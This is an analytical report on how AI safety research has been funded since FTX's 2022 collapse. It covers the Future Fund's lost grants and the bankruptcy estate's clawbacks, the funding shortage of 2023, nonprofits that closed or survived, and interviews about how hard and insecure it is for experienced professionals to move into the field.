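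In November, a news report about FTX's ties to a trading firm with the same owner led customers to withdraw their money, much of which FTX no longer had. The fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). They wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who signed the resignation letter, could no longer approve or promise payments, but they offered to answer grantees' questions in their personal capacities.

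### How much AI safety lost

Published figures for FTX's support of AI work range from $20 million to $530 million, mostly because they count different things. The larger totals below come from Kahn (2022), *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, and from *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, which repeats figures from the New York Times.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $132 million | The fund's 262 grants and investments for all causes by June 2022 |
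| $20 million | The 76 of those that were for AI |
| $160 million | The fund's awards for all causes by 1 September 2022 |
| About $32 million | Its AI safety awards from February to August, as estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| $530 million | Everything FTX and its associates gave or promised to more than 70 AI organisations |
| $500 million | The part of the $530 million that went to Anthropic |

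The $500 million was spent on shares in a company, and FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold those shares. No nonprofit had been relying on that money for salaries. Excluding it reduces the $530 million to $30 million, close to the *Overview's* estimate.

Even $32 million is probably more than grantees received, since it counts awards, not payments. Funders often pay large grants in instalments. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had received only the first part of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation when the rest was put on hold. The Future Fund also pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research website whose trustees looked into the donor and refused the money. Before the crash, a figure of $90 million circulated for the whole fund. It may be the amount the fund had paid by then or an older total of what it had promised.

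However, some money for AI safety appears under other headings. For example, the fund gave Longview $15 million to pass on to projects that Longview chose, and some of that could have gone to AI safety.

The dollar totals also don't show how many people were affected. Of the 262 grants made by June, 119 were for less than $50,000. These totaled only $2 million, but many paid for one person's living costs or training.

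### Why money in the bank wasn't safe

Some grantees who had already received their money couldn't be sure of keeping it. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate collects what it can for the people the company owes. It can do this through clawbacks, which are legal demands to return money the company paid out before it failed.

US law gave FTX's estate two main ways to recover payments. It could try to recover those made in the 90 days before the filing, from about mid-August 2022. It could also go back two years if it could show that FTX had moved money out of its creditors' reach or given it away while insolvent. These claims are harder to prove, but the two years covered every grant the Future Fund had paid, because the fund was less than nine months old.

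Many grants had come through FTX's charitable foundation, which wasn't part of the bankruptcy. That offered limited protection, because an estate can sometimes pursue money beyond its first recipient, but people who gave something of value for the money in good faith have a defence. The estate would therefore have found it very hard to take back wages a nonprofit's engineer had earned. An independent researcher with a grant in their own name was at greater risk of having to return the money.

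Suppose a nonprofit had $1.2 million in the bank, half of it from FTX, and spent $100,000 a month. Its money would last twelve months, or six if the director set the FTX half aside in case the estate asked for it back. If the director spent the FTX money and the estate then demanded it, the nonprofit would owe $600,000 it had already spent.

Lawyers who wrote for grantees in the first few days said it was too early to know who would have to repay, and encouraged people not to rush into big decisions. Some recipients stopped spending the money, while others needed it for rent. Several people asked whether a larger funder could guarantee grantees against clawbacks. One objection was that a grantee with a rich guarantor is more worth suing. Open Philanthropy didn't expect to offer a guarantee, but it did accept applications from grantees who wanted to replace FTX money they had set aside.

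The estate started with the largest donations. In October 2023, it asked the court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, for information about payments of at least $6.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments ran from May to September 2022, and the estate alleged that the nonprofit hadn't responded to requests to account for them voluntarily, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. If all the money came through the Future Fund, the nonprofit received about a fifth of the estimated $32 million.

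Others settled with the FTX estate, including Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and several other projects. It paid back $26,786,503, which was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* says that the money came either from FTX itself or from donors who had agreed to this use, so new donations wouldn't go to the estate. The charity then decided to turn its projects into separate organisations, partly because the previous year had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many in one legal entity. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX funds.

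By 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, according to *FTX Examiner Report*. Its lawyers had a list of over 1,200 donations, covering far more than AI safety, and concluded that the smallest weren't worth the cost of pursuing. Many people who had received less than $50,000 still got letters asking for the money back.

The estate's deadline for suing grant recipients passed in November 2024. Recipients it hadn't sued were then generally safe, unless they had agreed to extend the deadline or lived in a country whose law allowed more time. One grantee waited until the deadline had passed and then gave the whole grant to charity. Someone who had lived on a $40,000 grant in 2022 had spent two years not knowing whether they would have to repay it.

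### Emergency money and a higher bar

Open Philanthropy responded on the day the Future Fund's team resigned by pausing most new commitments on AI safety, biosecurity and growing the effective altruism community. It would still honour existing grants and consider urgent requests, but it expected many of FTX's grantees to apply to it. It explained in the announcement that with more applicants, it would have to turn down a larger share of them.

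It then invited those grantees to apply through a short form, using whatever they had already sent to the Future Fund. It aimed to answer by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if nothing was urgent. The staff gave some weight to the value of stability but otherwise judged the applications like any others, and they warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction.

Open Philanthropy's pause on most new longtermist funding commitments lasted until about the end of December. To set a new standard, its staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months and worked out how far down the list they could afford to go. About 40% of the money would have clearly qualified under the new standard, and another 30% would have qualified under certain conditions. Their best single estimate was that 55% of the money would have qualified, according to Open Philanthropy's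 *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

When one large funder fails, its grantees turn to the remaining funders, and competition gets harder for everyone. A nonprofit could therefore lose its funding because of FTX without ever having taken FTX's money. A nonprofit with grants from both the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy became more likely to lose Open Philanthropy's support just after it lost the Future Fund's.

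The 45% figure measures money, so it isn't the share of Open Philanthropy's grantees who lost their jobs. One organisation could also have some work above the bar and some below it. Open Philanthropy expected to end more grants than usual but said it generally gave organisations time to plan for this. It also expected its total spending in these areas to stay level or rise, with more of the money going to other projects.

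Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees with career transitions. It doesn't say how many people this supported, but at $50,000 each it would have been about 15. The figure excludes grants to affected organisations, which Open Philanthropy lists separately.

Smaller groups also tried to help. Two days after the bankruptcy, the AI safety organisation Nonlinear announced emergency funding, and by 21 November somebody had set up a job-matching service for affected grantees, as the links under Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* show. But the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of LTFF, seems to have stopped paying some grants it had already approved.

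### The shortage of 2023

By July 2023, the funding shortage had affected people who had never applied to FTX. That month, John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that funders used to complain of too few good projects but now had too little money. He based this mostly on conversations with grantmakers. He thought applicants should ask for less, and that grants for training newcomers made much less sense than before.

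*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that Lightspeed Grants had about $5 million to give and received around 600 applications, while a similar scheme run by Nonlinear received around 500. If Lightspeed had funded every application, the average grant would have been about $8,300. Many of the applications may have been weak or sent to both schemes, so the totals don't show how many good projects went unfunded.

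LTFF wanted $6.2 million for six months, according to Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers. This included $1 million a month for grants and a total of $200,000 for running costs. The fund expected only about $700,000 in donations. Open Philanthropy had offered to add $2 for every $1 that others gave, which would bring the total to $2.1 million and leave a gap of $4.1 million.

FTX was only part of the reason. Donors had lost money on technology shares and cryptocurrency, and other organisations were asking them for help. Open Philanthropy had also replaced its guaranteed support with the matching offer, partly because both sides wanted LTFF to be more independent. LTFF's target was also higher than its usual spending. It paid out $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023, or about $760,000 a month, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues.

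The people waiting included many graduates of the MATS fellowship who wanted to continue the research they had started there. LTFF's managers thought these applications were urgent and unusually good.

The shortage began to ease in September. LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. That was only about half of its original target, but Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months. EA Funds (2023) reported that donors had used up the whole $3.5 million match by 21 December, which implies a total of at least $5.25 million, or about 85% of the target.

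### FTX, the stock market or growth?

Comparing funding in 2022 and 2023 gives a rough idea of how much FTX's collapse contributed to the squeeze. A commenter on Wentworth's post put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at over $70 million in 2022 and LTFF's at about $5 million. *Observations* put SFF's giving that year at roughly $18 million, including some for other causes.

| Funder | 2022, $ million | 2023, $ million | Change |
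|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 70 | 46 | −24 |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 | 0 | −32 |
| SFF | 18 | 30 | +12 |
| LTFF | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Total | 125 | 80 | −45 |

On these figures, funding fell by 36%. If none of SFF's 2022 money had been for AI safety, the fall would have been 25%, from $107 million to $80 million, so the true figure is probably between the two. The Future Fund's disappearance was the largest single loss, but the drop in Open Philanthropy's grantmaking was three-quarters as large. Some of that drop may only reflect how Open Philanthropy recorded multi-year grants.

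Open Philanthropy's available assets also lost almost half their value during 2022, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023), and it cut its spending plans halfway through the year, months before FTX failed. Those first cuts mostly spared AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommended about $650 million for all causes instead of the roughly $800 million it had planned, and a $150 million cut in its support for global health charities accounts for the whole difference. The higher bar for AI safety came after FTX failed, but the announcement also cited falling share prices and the growth of the field.

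The field had grown from perhaps 20 full-time technical researchers at the end of 2016 to about 300 in September 2022. FTX probably caused some of that growth by paying people to start projects that then needed another funder. Grantmakers were also scarce. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy had only one working mainly on technical AI safety, so some good applicants may have gone unfunded even though Open Philanthropy had money to spend.

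A general fall in funding must have looked unlikely to someone considering a job in the spring of 2022. Open Philanthropy aimed to double its giving that year and triple it by 2025 (Karnofsky and Berger, 2022, *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*), and the Future Fund was talking about giving $1 billion. A year later, Open Philanthropy had no definite goal for its giving in 2024 or 2025.

The optimists were right about AI safety funding in the long run. Open Philanthropy gave the field about $400 million in 2025, more than five times its 2022 total. But that didn't help a researcher whose grant ended in March 2023, because a household with a mortgage and four months of savings can't wait two years for funding to recover.

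### Jobs lost and people who applied anyway

Nobody has published a count of the jobs lost or offers withdrawn because of the collapse. The career grants and the job-matching service show that some people needed new work, but not how many.

If half of the $32 million never arrived or went back to the estate, and one job costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the field would have lost roughly 80 person-years of work, a lot for a field with about 300 technical researchers. The real loss was probably smaller, since some of the money was for prizes and computing, and other funders replaced part of it. Some of the loss would have come from projects that never hired anyone rather than from layoffs.

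The collapse also didn't stop people from trying to enter the field. Hundreds applied to Lightspeed and Nonlinear while money was short, and one commenter on Wentworth's post, who had been to a conference in London, was struck by how many skilled people were moving over from other fields. This level of interest in 2023 suggests that fear of losing a grant wasn't enough to keep most people out.

That argument has two problems. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, and the sudden interest in AI could easily have outweighed any fear about funding. Also, some applicants were trying to replace money they had lost, and the totals don't separate a student who wants a summer stipend from an engineer with two children. The applications show that many people would accept the risk, but not that experienced practitioners would.

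The damage to the field's reputation is harder to measure than the loss of money. Bankman-Fried was one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism, which had close ties to AI safety, and news coverage of the fraud often discussed the two together. Effective Ventures hired a law firm to investigate its links to FTX. The firm held dozens of interviews, read tens of thousands of messages and found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the crimes. Engineers who saw only the headlines may still have decided to avoid the whole community, and more grant money or longer contracts wouldn't change their minds. If many practitioners felt this way, it would be easy to wrongly blame a lack of applications after 2022 on fear of losing the job.

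## Organisations that ran short of money, and ones that did not

FTX's collapse hit many nonprofits at once, but nonprofits also run out of money individually, and people at five of them have described how it happened. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), directed by Jason Green-Lowe (2025), lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. Arkose tried to bring experienced machine-learning professionals into safety research. Apart Research runs weekend research contests and a fellowship, and AI Safety Camp runs a part-time online training programme. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the web forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley.

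| Organisation | Main sources of money | Low point | Staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | Large donors, including SFF | May 2025: five weeks of costs in the bank | Ten faced layoff | Closed |
| Arkose | Grants | Mid-2025: little money left and no new grant | The team moved on | Closed |
| Apart Research | Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF | June 2025: money due to run out | About four full-time by November | Running in November 2025 |
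| AI Safety Camp | SFF and small donors | January 2024: nothing for salaries | One left, two worked unpaid and later got back pay | Running in 2026 |
| Lightcone | Open Philanthropy, later mostly private donors | December 2025: $1.4 million needed to avoid closing | Jobs depended on a yearly appeal | Running in 2026 |

### Two that closed

In 2024, CAIP found hiring much harder than fundraising. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding each new employee and about one hour raising that person's pay for the year. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. CAIP reached its full size of ten in January 2025, but by May its funding had dropped by more than half. It had about $150,000 in cash and was spending $133,000 a month, so anyone hired in January faced losing their job within five months of joining.

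CAIP couldn't save itself by cutting costs, because more than 90% of its budget went on salaries and health insurance. It still hoped for money from five sources, but SFF probably wouldn't pay before September. Green-Lowe encouraged staff to look for other jobs and planned to keep some cash to pay for unused holiday and close in an orderly way. CAIP shut down soon afterwards.

CAIP had asked eight possible donors for money, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and LTFF, and all had refused. They don't seem to have decided independently. If they had, and each had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of eight refusals would have been 0.4%. Some told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money. Others preferred different grants or had stopped believing that politics was an effective way to make AI safer. Former staff have also acknowledged that CAIP hired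 too fast, put some people in roles that didn't suit them and lost two founding team members early on. A lack of money was the immediate cause of the closure, but doubts about strategy and management probably explain much of why the funding stopped.

Arkose's closure is especially relevant to experienced practitioners because its whole purpose was to recruit them. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff had one-on-one calls with 311 professionals, 179 of whom they found by emailing people who had published at the main machine-learning conferences. About half of the 311 gave feedback straight after the first call, and 78% of those, about 126 people, said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

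In its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder of this kind of work and several minor ones. Most gave little or no explanation for refusing. The team couldn't afford to redesign the programme by guesswork, so Arkose closed. Arkose guessed that funders worried that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off. Funders may also have wanted evidence that people had changed jobs, which a survey taken minutes after a call can't provide. Coefficient gave AI safety about $400 million that year, so a general shortage of money is unlikely to explain the refusals.

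### Staying open on less

Apart's money was due to run out in June 2025. It asked for $954,800 to pay for another year, about 40% more than the $680,000 or so it had raised in the previous twelve months. Most of the new money would have paid eight full-time staff an average of $86,400 each. Apart could have kept its research and events going for three months with $238,700, but with $120,000 it would have had to cut staff and all its programmes.

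Apart Research's funding crisis began when the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) turned down a grant renewal. Apart had been confident of getting it because it had outperformed its previous grant. Apart reports that the fund manager who handled the application rated it the second-best they had reviewed, but LTFF was short of money itself and couldn't afford a grant that large. Apart had also grown on the assumption that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. It now thinks it should perhaps have stayed at its mid-2024 size for longer.

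Apart Research depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF for the general support that kept the whole organisation going. It also had company sponsors, paid research contracts and many grants for specific projects, but the project grants couldn't replace general support, so an applicant who only counted donors would have thought Apart safer than it was. In November 2025, it had about four full-time staff. It had hoped to pay for eight, but the difference doesn't mean that it laid off four people. It was asking for $80,000 to $100,000 for each of three further hires.

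At the end of 2023, AI Safety Camp held $354,000 but couldn't use any of it for salaries. It had frozen $255,000 in case FTX's bankruptcy estate asked for the money back, and SFF had earmarked the other $99,000 for participants' stipends. In June that year, the camp had frozen a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the other two ran the next edition as volunteers.

In January 2024, AI Safety Camp warned that its current edition might be its last, because the organisers had no savings left to run another. They needed $28,000 for a minimal version. Donors responded, and later that year the organisers had enough for the next edition and their own back pay. In 2025, the camp was again relying on private donors, and a $40,000 appeal would have paid two organisers $30,500 each. By early 2026, it was raising money for its twelfth edition, with SFF matching donations.

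The camp survived, but few experienced practitioners could have stayed with it. Someone whose household has fixed costs of $90,000 a year would need that much in savings to work unpaid for a year.

The organisers gave several reasons for their trouble besides a lack of money in the field. They had barely applied to Open Philanthropy, because its programmes didn't seem to fit, and one organiser had publicly criticised it for supporting AI companies. They had also spent little time getting to know funders. The person who assessed them for both SFF and LTFF told them he wasn't very interested in most of their projects.

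Others disagreed about whether the camp was still good. One commenter saw a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing, citing newer competitors such as MATS and few recent publications. A former participant, who later worked at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the refusals "insane" and donated €5,000. Another critic, in the discussion of *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)*, thought the project could attract funding under different leaders. If that critic is right, the camp's insecurity had more to do with its relations with funders than with the field's finances.

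### When the funder still has the money

A funder can also stop supporting some areas while giving more to others. In 2024, Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer, announced that it would leave several smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It planned to keep increasing its giving elsewhere, and said the decision didn't reflect the value of the affected grantees' work.

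Good Ventures explained that its leaders didn't have enough time and energy for so many causes. In the discussion under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Dustin Moskovitz said that attention, stress and political influence limited him more than money did. He had doubts about research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. He thought it encouraged people to associate AI safety with "Terminator scenarios". Some grantees concluded that he was mainly protecting his reputation, but he said they had misread him. Berger apologised to grantees on Open Philanthropy's behalf for the surprise.

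Five percent of Open Philanthropy's 2022 giving was about $33 million. That is close to the estimated total of FTX's AI safety awards, although much of what Good Ventures dropped was animal welfare work. A grantee in an area Good Ventures dropped could lose most of its income from a small change in the funder's portfolio.

Lightcone was one of them. Open Philanthropy had already narrowed its support in 2023, when it recommended $2.96 million over two years, according to its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023). That included a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except exploratory work on new projects and LessWrong, the main forum of the rationality movement, which tries to improve how people reason. *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, by Pollock, quotes Lightcone's own account that, after the 2024 decision, Open Philanthropy couldn't use Good Ventures'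 money for organisations involved in almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work.

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure turned to the public for about $3 million for the following year. Donations covered the $3.1 million it needed in 2025. That December it asked for another $2 million and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. One of its donation pages, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,457,155.

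Lightcone also earns much more than most AI safety nonprofits. Lighthaven took in about $3.2 million from clients in 2025, but it cost $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and donations covered the $400,000 shortfall. Without the interest, the venue would have had a surplus of $600,000 to spend on LessWrong. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million in interest that it had put off from 2024. Lightcone needed new donors because Good Ventures withdrew, but part of the money it needed was for an expensive building it had chosen to take on.

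When an organisation loses a funder, others sometimes replace part of the money. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, lost Good Ventures' support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another foundation agreed to support its insect welfare work through 2026, but its other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also seems to have lost a significant amount of funding for research on digital sentience. It had replaced some of that, but no funder had made a long-term commitment.

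In October 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed its decision. Berger reported that it would again consider funding research on digital minds, more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas. Researchers who had left those subjects in 2024 may have found other careers by then. Longer grants would have delayed their departure and reserves would have given them more notice, but neither could have persuaded Good Ventures to keep funding the work.

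### Organisations that kept hiring

Not all the organisations that grew during these years had many funders. Kairos, founded in 2024 to bring more people into AI safety, has received a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient. It doubled its staff in six months, planned to double it again in the next six, and had ten roles open. The grant's yearly value is about fifteen times what CAIP needed to stay open.

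Kairos is expanding because money is plentiful, as CAIP and Apart did. The main difference is that Kairos has two years of funding agreed in advance, while CAIP hired assuming that donors would be as generous the next year. But if Coefficient renewed only half of the $50 million, Kairos would have to cut many more jobs than CAIP did.

Several financially stable organisations have long-term funding commitments from more than one source. FAR.AI had such commitments about three years after it was founded. ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit that works mainly on AI policy and standards, expected its grants from Coefficient and SFF to cover its basic budget until the end of 2028, though some still awaited final approval. A separate research team at ALTER has funding until about the end of 2027, partly from British government bodies. A new employee there could therefore expect about two years of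 funded work.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering, aims to keep twelve months of reserves. It was seeking $400,000 to maintain reserves at that level and expand in 2026, and planned to hire a community coordinator (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). It had just been through major leadership changes.

With twelve months of reserves, CAIP would have had $1.6 million instead of $150,000. It could have waited for every funder still considering its application and, if they all refused, given its staff several months' notice. It might also have had time to answer the criticisms circulating about it. But the reserves themselves wouldn't have changed anyone's opinion of its work, and CAIP might still have closed, a year later.

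Young organisations struggle to build reserves because funders tend to pay only what the work costs. In the discussion of Good Ventures' withdrawal, one commenter gave the example of a $200,000 grant for a project that costs about $200,000. A nonprofit that could save 10% of its income each year and spent the rest would take two and a quarter years to build a three-month reserve and nine years to build a twelve-month one. CAIP was less than two years old when it ran out of money. A funder could solve this by giving a new organisation a reserve at the start, but that money would then not be available for other grants.

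An organisation can be hiring without having long-term money. Forethought was hiring when it made its 2025 appeal, and someone who joined a few months later would have had less than a year of secured pay unless the appeal succeeded. The jobs might still have been safe, since a year is enough time for several funders to decide.

The clearest difference between the organisations that grew and those that closed was whether a large funder wanted more of their work. Reserves and second funders matter most after a large funder has declined. Apart and AI Safety Camp found enough smaller donors to continue, while CAIP needed $1.6 million a year and had too little time to raise it.

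### Where the staff went

Hardly any public information exists about what happened to people who lost jobs at these organisations. One of AI Safety Camp's organisers left the camp but stayed in the field, returning to research. Some of CAIP's staff were looking for jobs before it closed. Its three government relations specialists each had at least ten years of experience in Washington, so they could probably find work, though not necessarily on AI safety.

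Quick rehiring can make a closure much less costly for staff. In the earlier household example, halving the time without pay more than halved the cost of the risk. Kairos had as many open roles as CAIP had staff, but the same people couldn't necessarily fill them. A lobbyist may not want to run student events, and the jobs weren't necessarily open at the same time.

Staff who move to another AI safety nonprofit may face the same risk again. If Coefficient is the main funder of both employers, the new job protects them from trouble at the first organisation but not from a change of policy at Coefficient. Moving to an AI company or a university would reduce that risk, but it would mean leaving the nonprofit sector.

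### How many jobs end this way?

Organisations appeal to the public when they are in trouble but seldom write a long post about a routine grant renewal. Suppose that in one year ten of 100 nonprofits run short of money and the other 90 get their grants renewed. If eight of the ten appeal publicly and nine of the 90 announce their grants, 47% of the 17 posts are about a crisis, though only 10% of the nonprofits had one. An engineer who learns about the field from such posts could easily think its jobs are much riskier than they are.

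Directors appealing for funds have good reason to describe the worst case clearly, because donors respond to urgency and an honest warning of closure may prevent it. AI Safety Camp and Lightcone both continued after such warnings.

Some funding shortfalls never become public. Apart reported that other AI safety organisations, which it declined to name, had faced similar gaps throughout 2023–25 without announcing them. Managers may fear that a public appeal will scare away staff and donors. A nonprofit can also shrink by not replacing people who leave, or end a contractor's work without calling it a layoff. When independent researchers fail to get another grant, there is usually no public record of it.

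The known job losses are small compared with the 10% yearly risk in the household example. If AI safety nonprofits employed 1,000 people in 2025, which is only a guess, 10% would have been 100 jobs. CAIP's ten jobs, Arkose's small team and perhaps a few posts at Apart come to about 15 or 20, or 2% at most. Unreported layoffs could make the true figure several times higher, but they would have to be very common for it to reach 10% among employees. People on individual grants may well face a risk that high.

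A proper count would start with a list of every AI safety nonprofit on a given date, including projects inside fiscal sponsors, and follow all of them for several years. Coefficient's and SFF's published grants could provide much of the list. Charities' tax returns give the number of employees, but they come out late, don't explain why anyone left and don't separate a sponsored project's staff from the rest of the sponsor's. Researchers would therefore have to ask employers and former staff about layoffs, expired contracts, pay cuts and months of unpaid work.

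They would also need to ask both the organisation and its funders why a grant ended, because the two accounts can differ widely, as they did for CAIP. They would have to follow up with people six months and a year after they left, and record whether they had a job, what it paid and whether it was still in AI safety. Coefficient could collect much of this by adding a few questions to the reports its grantees already write, as long as it also contacted grantees it had stopped funding.

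## What practitioners and employers say

Finding out why experienced practitioners stay away from AI safety nonprofits requires asking them. The nonprofits have publicly reported few layoffs, but practitioners may not know that, and they may have reasons unrelated to job security.

The best attempt so far to record what practitioners and employers say is a set of 25 interviews from 2026. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety, who had worked for an average of 15 years. The other seven were with recruitment specialists and leaders of organisations.

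Most of them had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications, conferences and mentoring. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Three said they could afford the move themselves but knew people who couldn't. Three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship. One person who did get into the field thought the grants were hard to understand from outside. Seven had reached a point where they felt they couldn't keep going.

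Seven out of 18 is 39%, but that figure probably doesn't hold for everyone who tries. Most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article about problems in the field's hiring, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to volunteer. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. Few seem to have been machine-learning specialists, and their backgrounds included law, government, healthcare, communications, education and technology.

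The published findings contain a lot about the cost of entering the field and very little about losing a job afterwards. The cost of entry is a different risk from the one in the common explanation, and it can be much larger. If the household with a $180,000 salary went six months without pay while one partner tried to enter the field, it would lose $90,000, and the six months might not lead to a job. A 10% yearly chance of a four-month gap would take 15 years to produce the same expected loss. Some of the 18 avoided going without pay by preparing in the evenings while they kept their old jobs, but few people could fit a full-time fellowship around another job.

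### Grants, mortgages and children

In 2022, someone whose friend had urged them to become a grant-funded researcher and writer asked on an online forum whether this was sensible. They could see why a recent graduate might take a one-year grant, but they wanted to know whether grants were viable for someone in mid-career who wanted a stable home and a family, and whether people really expected to live on one grant after another.

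The replies were mixed. One independent researcher had left a job only after the first year's grant was final, and had since always received a renewal well before the money ran out. Another person warned that a first grant is often a test. A funder may reasonably back a newcomer with only a 20% chance of doing outstanding work, to find out whether they can, but this gives the newcomer much less security than an ordinary job.

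A founder of Apollo Research went further in 2023, claiming that almost nobody with a family or work experience was willing to take the risk of independent research. But the founder thought that many engineers at technology companies would join an AI safety organisation if one had room for them. On this view, people with families who avoid living on personal grants might still join a nonprofit.

Apollo's hiring gives this view some support. Apollo was new and was hiring in the year after FTX collapsed, so its jobs can't have looked very safe. Yet many of its applicants could have worked at companies such as Google or Meta, and some already did. The founder guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many suitable people as jobs. The low figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the high one was for those who would need up to half a year and good mentoring.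 The founder gave no data for these guesses and admitted to being biased, having just started an organisation.

The clearest case of insecurity driving someone away also comes from 2023, when a former grantee wrote that job security had been a huge reason for leaving grant-funded work and that other grantees often complained about it. The writer thought funders who offered only short grants were missing good candidates, including parents and people with big mortgages. This account is stronger evidence than a guess about what other people would do, because the writer had left. However, it too is about personal grants, which offer less protection than employment.

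Having children can also push people towards the field. Some of the professionals interviewed in 2026 said parenthood had strengthened their sense of responsibility for how AI turns out. A parent may therefore have a stronger reason to move into the field but less freedom to do so.

### Trying to get in during 2026

By June 2026, Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, had spent six months treating paid work as a side project. As a volunteer, she had redesigned one AI safety website and was finishing work on another, but she hadn't yet signed a paid contract in the field. Marais (2026) points out in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* that freelancers are used to working without a clear path and that most people may not be.

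Several people described similar experiences in the replies. Karen Maria Alston said one of her career mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and a need to earn money. Another person had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for operations work in AI safety or similar fields. Davidson made the same complaint elsewhere, describing months of effort, mostly on one's own time and money, which people in mid-career or later find harder to spare.

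The reply closest to an experienced practitioner's came from a full-time software engineer who wanted to work on how AI affects animals. The engineer would happily have taken a big pay cut to do this full time, but the huge amount of work needed to get a paid position deterred them. They had already lost places on funded programmes to stronger candidates. They didn't mention the risk of losing such a job later.

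Green, a father who works in data analytics and engineering, looked into jobs at effective altruism organisations and decided against them. He said they had few openings and a very high bar, and that busy hiring teams would choose people whose backgrounds they recognised. He moved to another job he liked more. The common explanation is about people like Green, who considered the work and turned away, but competition seems to have mattered more to him than insecurity. His account and one software engineer's are not enough to settle the question, and Green was writing about a wider group of organisations than AI safety nonprofits.

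### 670 applications for one job

One organisation in the 2026 interviews received 670 applications for a single special projects position. This seems at first to conflict with the idea that people avoid such jobs because of the risk.

But a special projects job attracts generalists, so its applicant count is weak evidence about the supply of machine-learning engineers. The same people may also apply to many organisations, so ten jobs with 670 applications each could have far fewer than 6,700 applicants between them. Some applications aren't serious. Recruiters reported that AI was writing a growing number of them, and one recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs.

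The total also doesn't show how many suitable people chose not to apply. If 30 of the 670 applicants have the experience the employer hoped for, they may be the only 30 such people, or there may be another 270 who ruled the job out because of its funding. The employer would receive the same applications in either case.

Employers disagree about how good the applicants are. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, reports anecdotes of hundreds applying for generalist jobs and almost none meeting the standard. The difference may come partly from when in the hiring process employers judge applicants. One organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

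Good applicants are still unlikely to get any particular job. If an employer chose at random among 20 equally good people, each would have a 5% chance and would need to reach that stage about 14 times to have an even chance of at least one offer. At four hours per application, that is 56 hours of work before any tests or trials. An engineer who can get a company job with much less effort may give up on AI safety before considering who funds the employer.

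### What employers think the problem is

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. They described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations may be unable to grow even when they have money, and they look for people who need little supervision. MATS's account of why hiring is difficult doesn't include low pay or job insecurity.

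That omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interviews were meant to help training programmes prepare candidates, and pay and contracts weren't the main subject. Employers also know why they reject applicants but can only guess why other people never apply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also describes a shortage of senior researchers, but it draws heavily on MATS's work, so it adds little independent support.

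Employers reject juniors because supervisors are scarce, but this doesn't explain why so few experienced people are available to supervise. Part of the reason may be that by "senior" employers mean someone who can choose good research questions and work independently on AI safety. An engineer with ten years at a technology company may be excellent at building systems and still need supervision in research.

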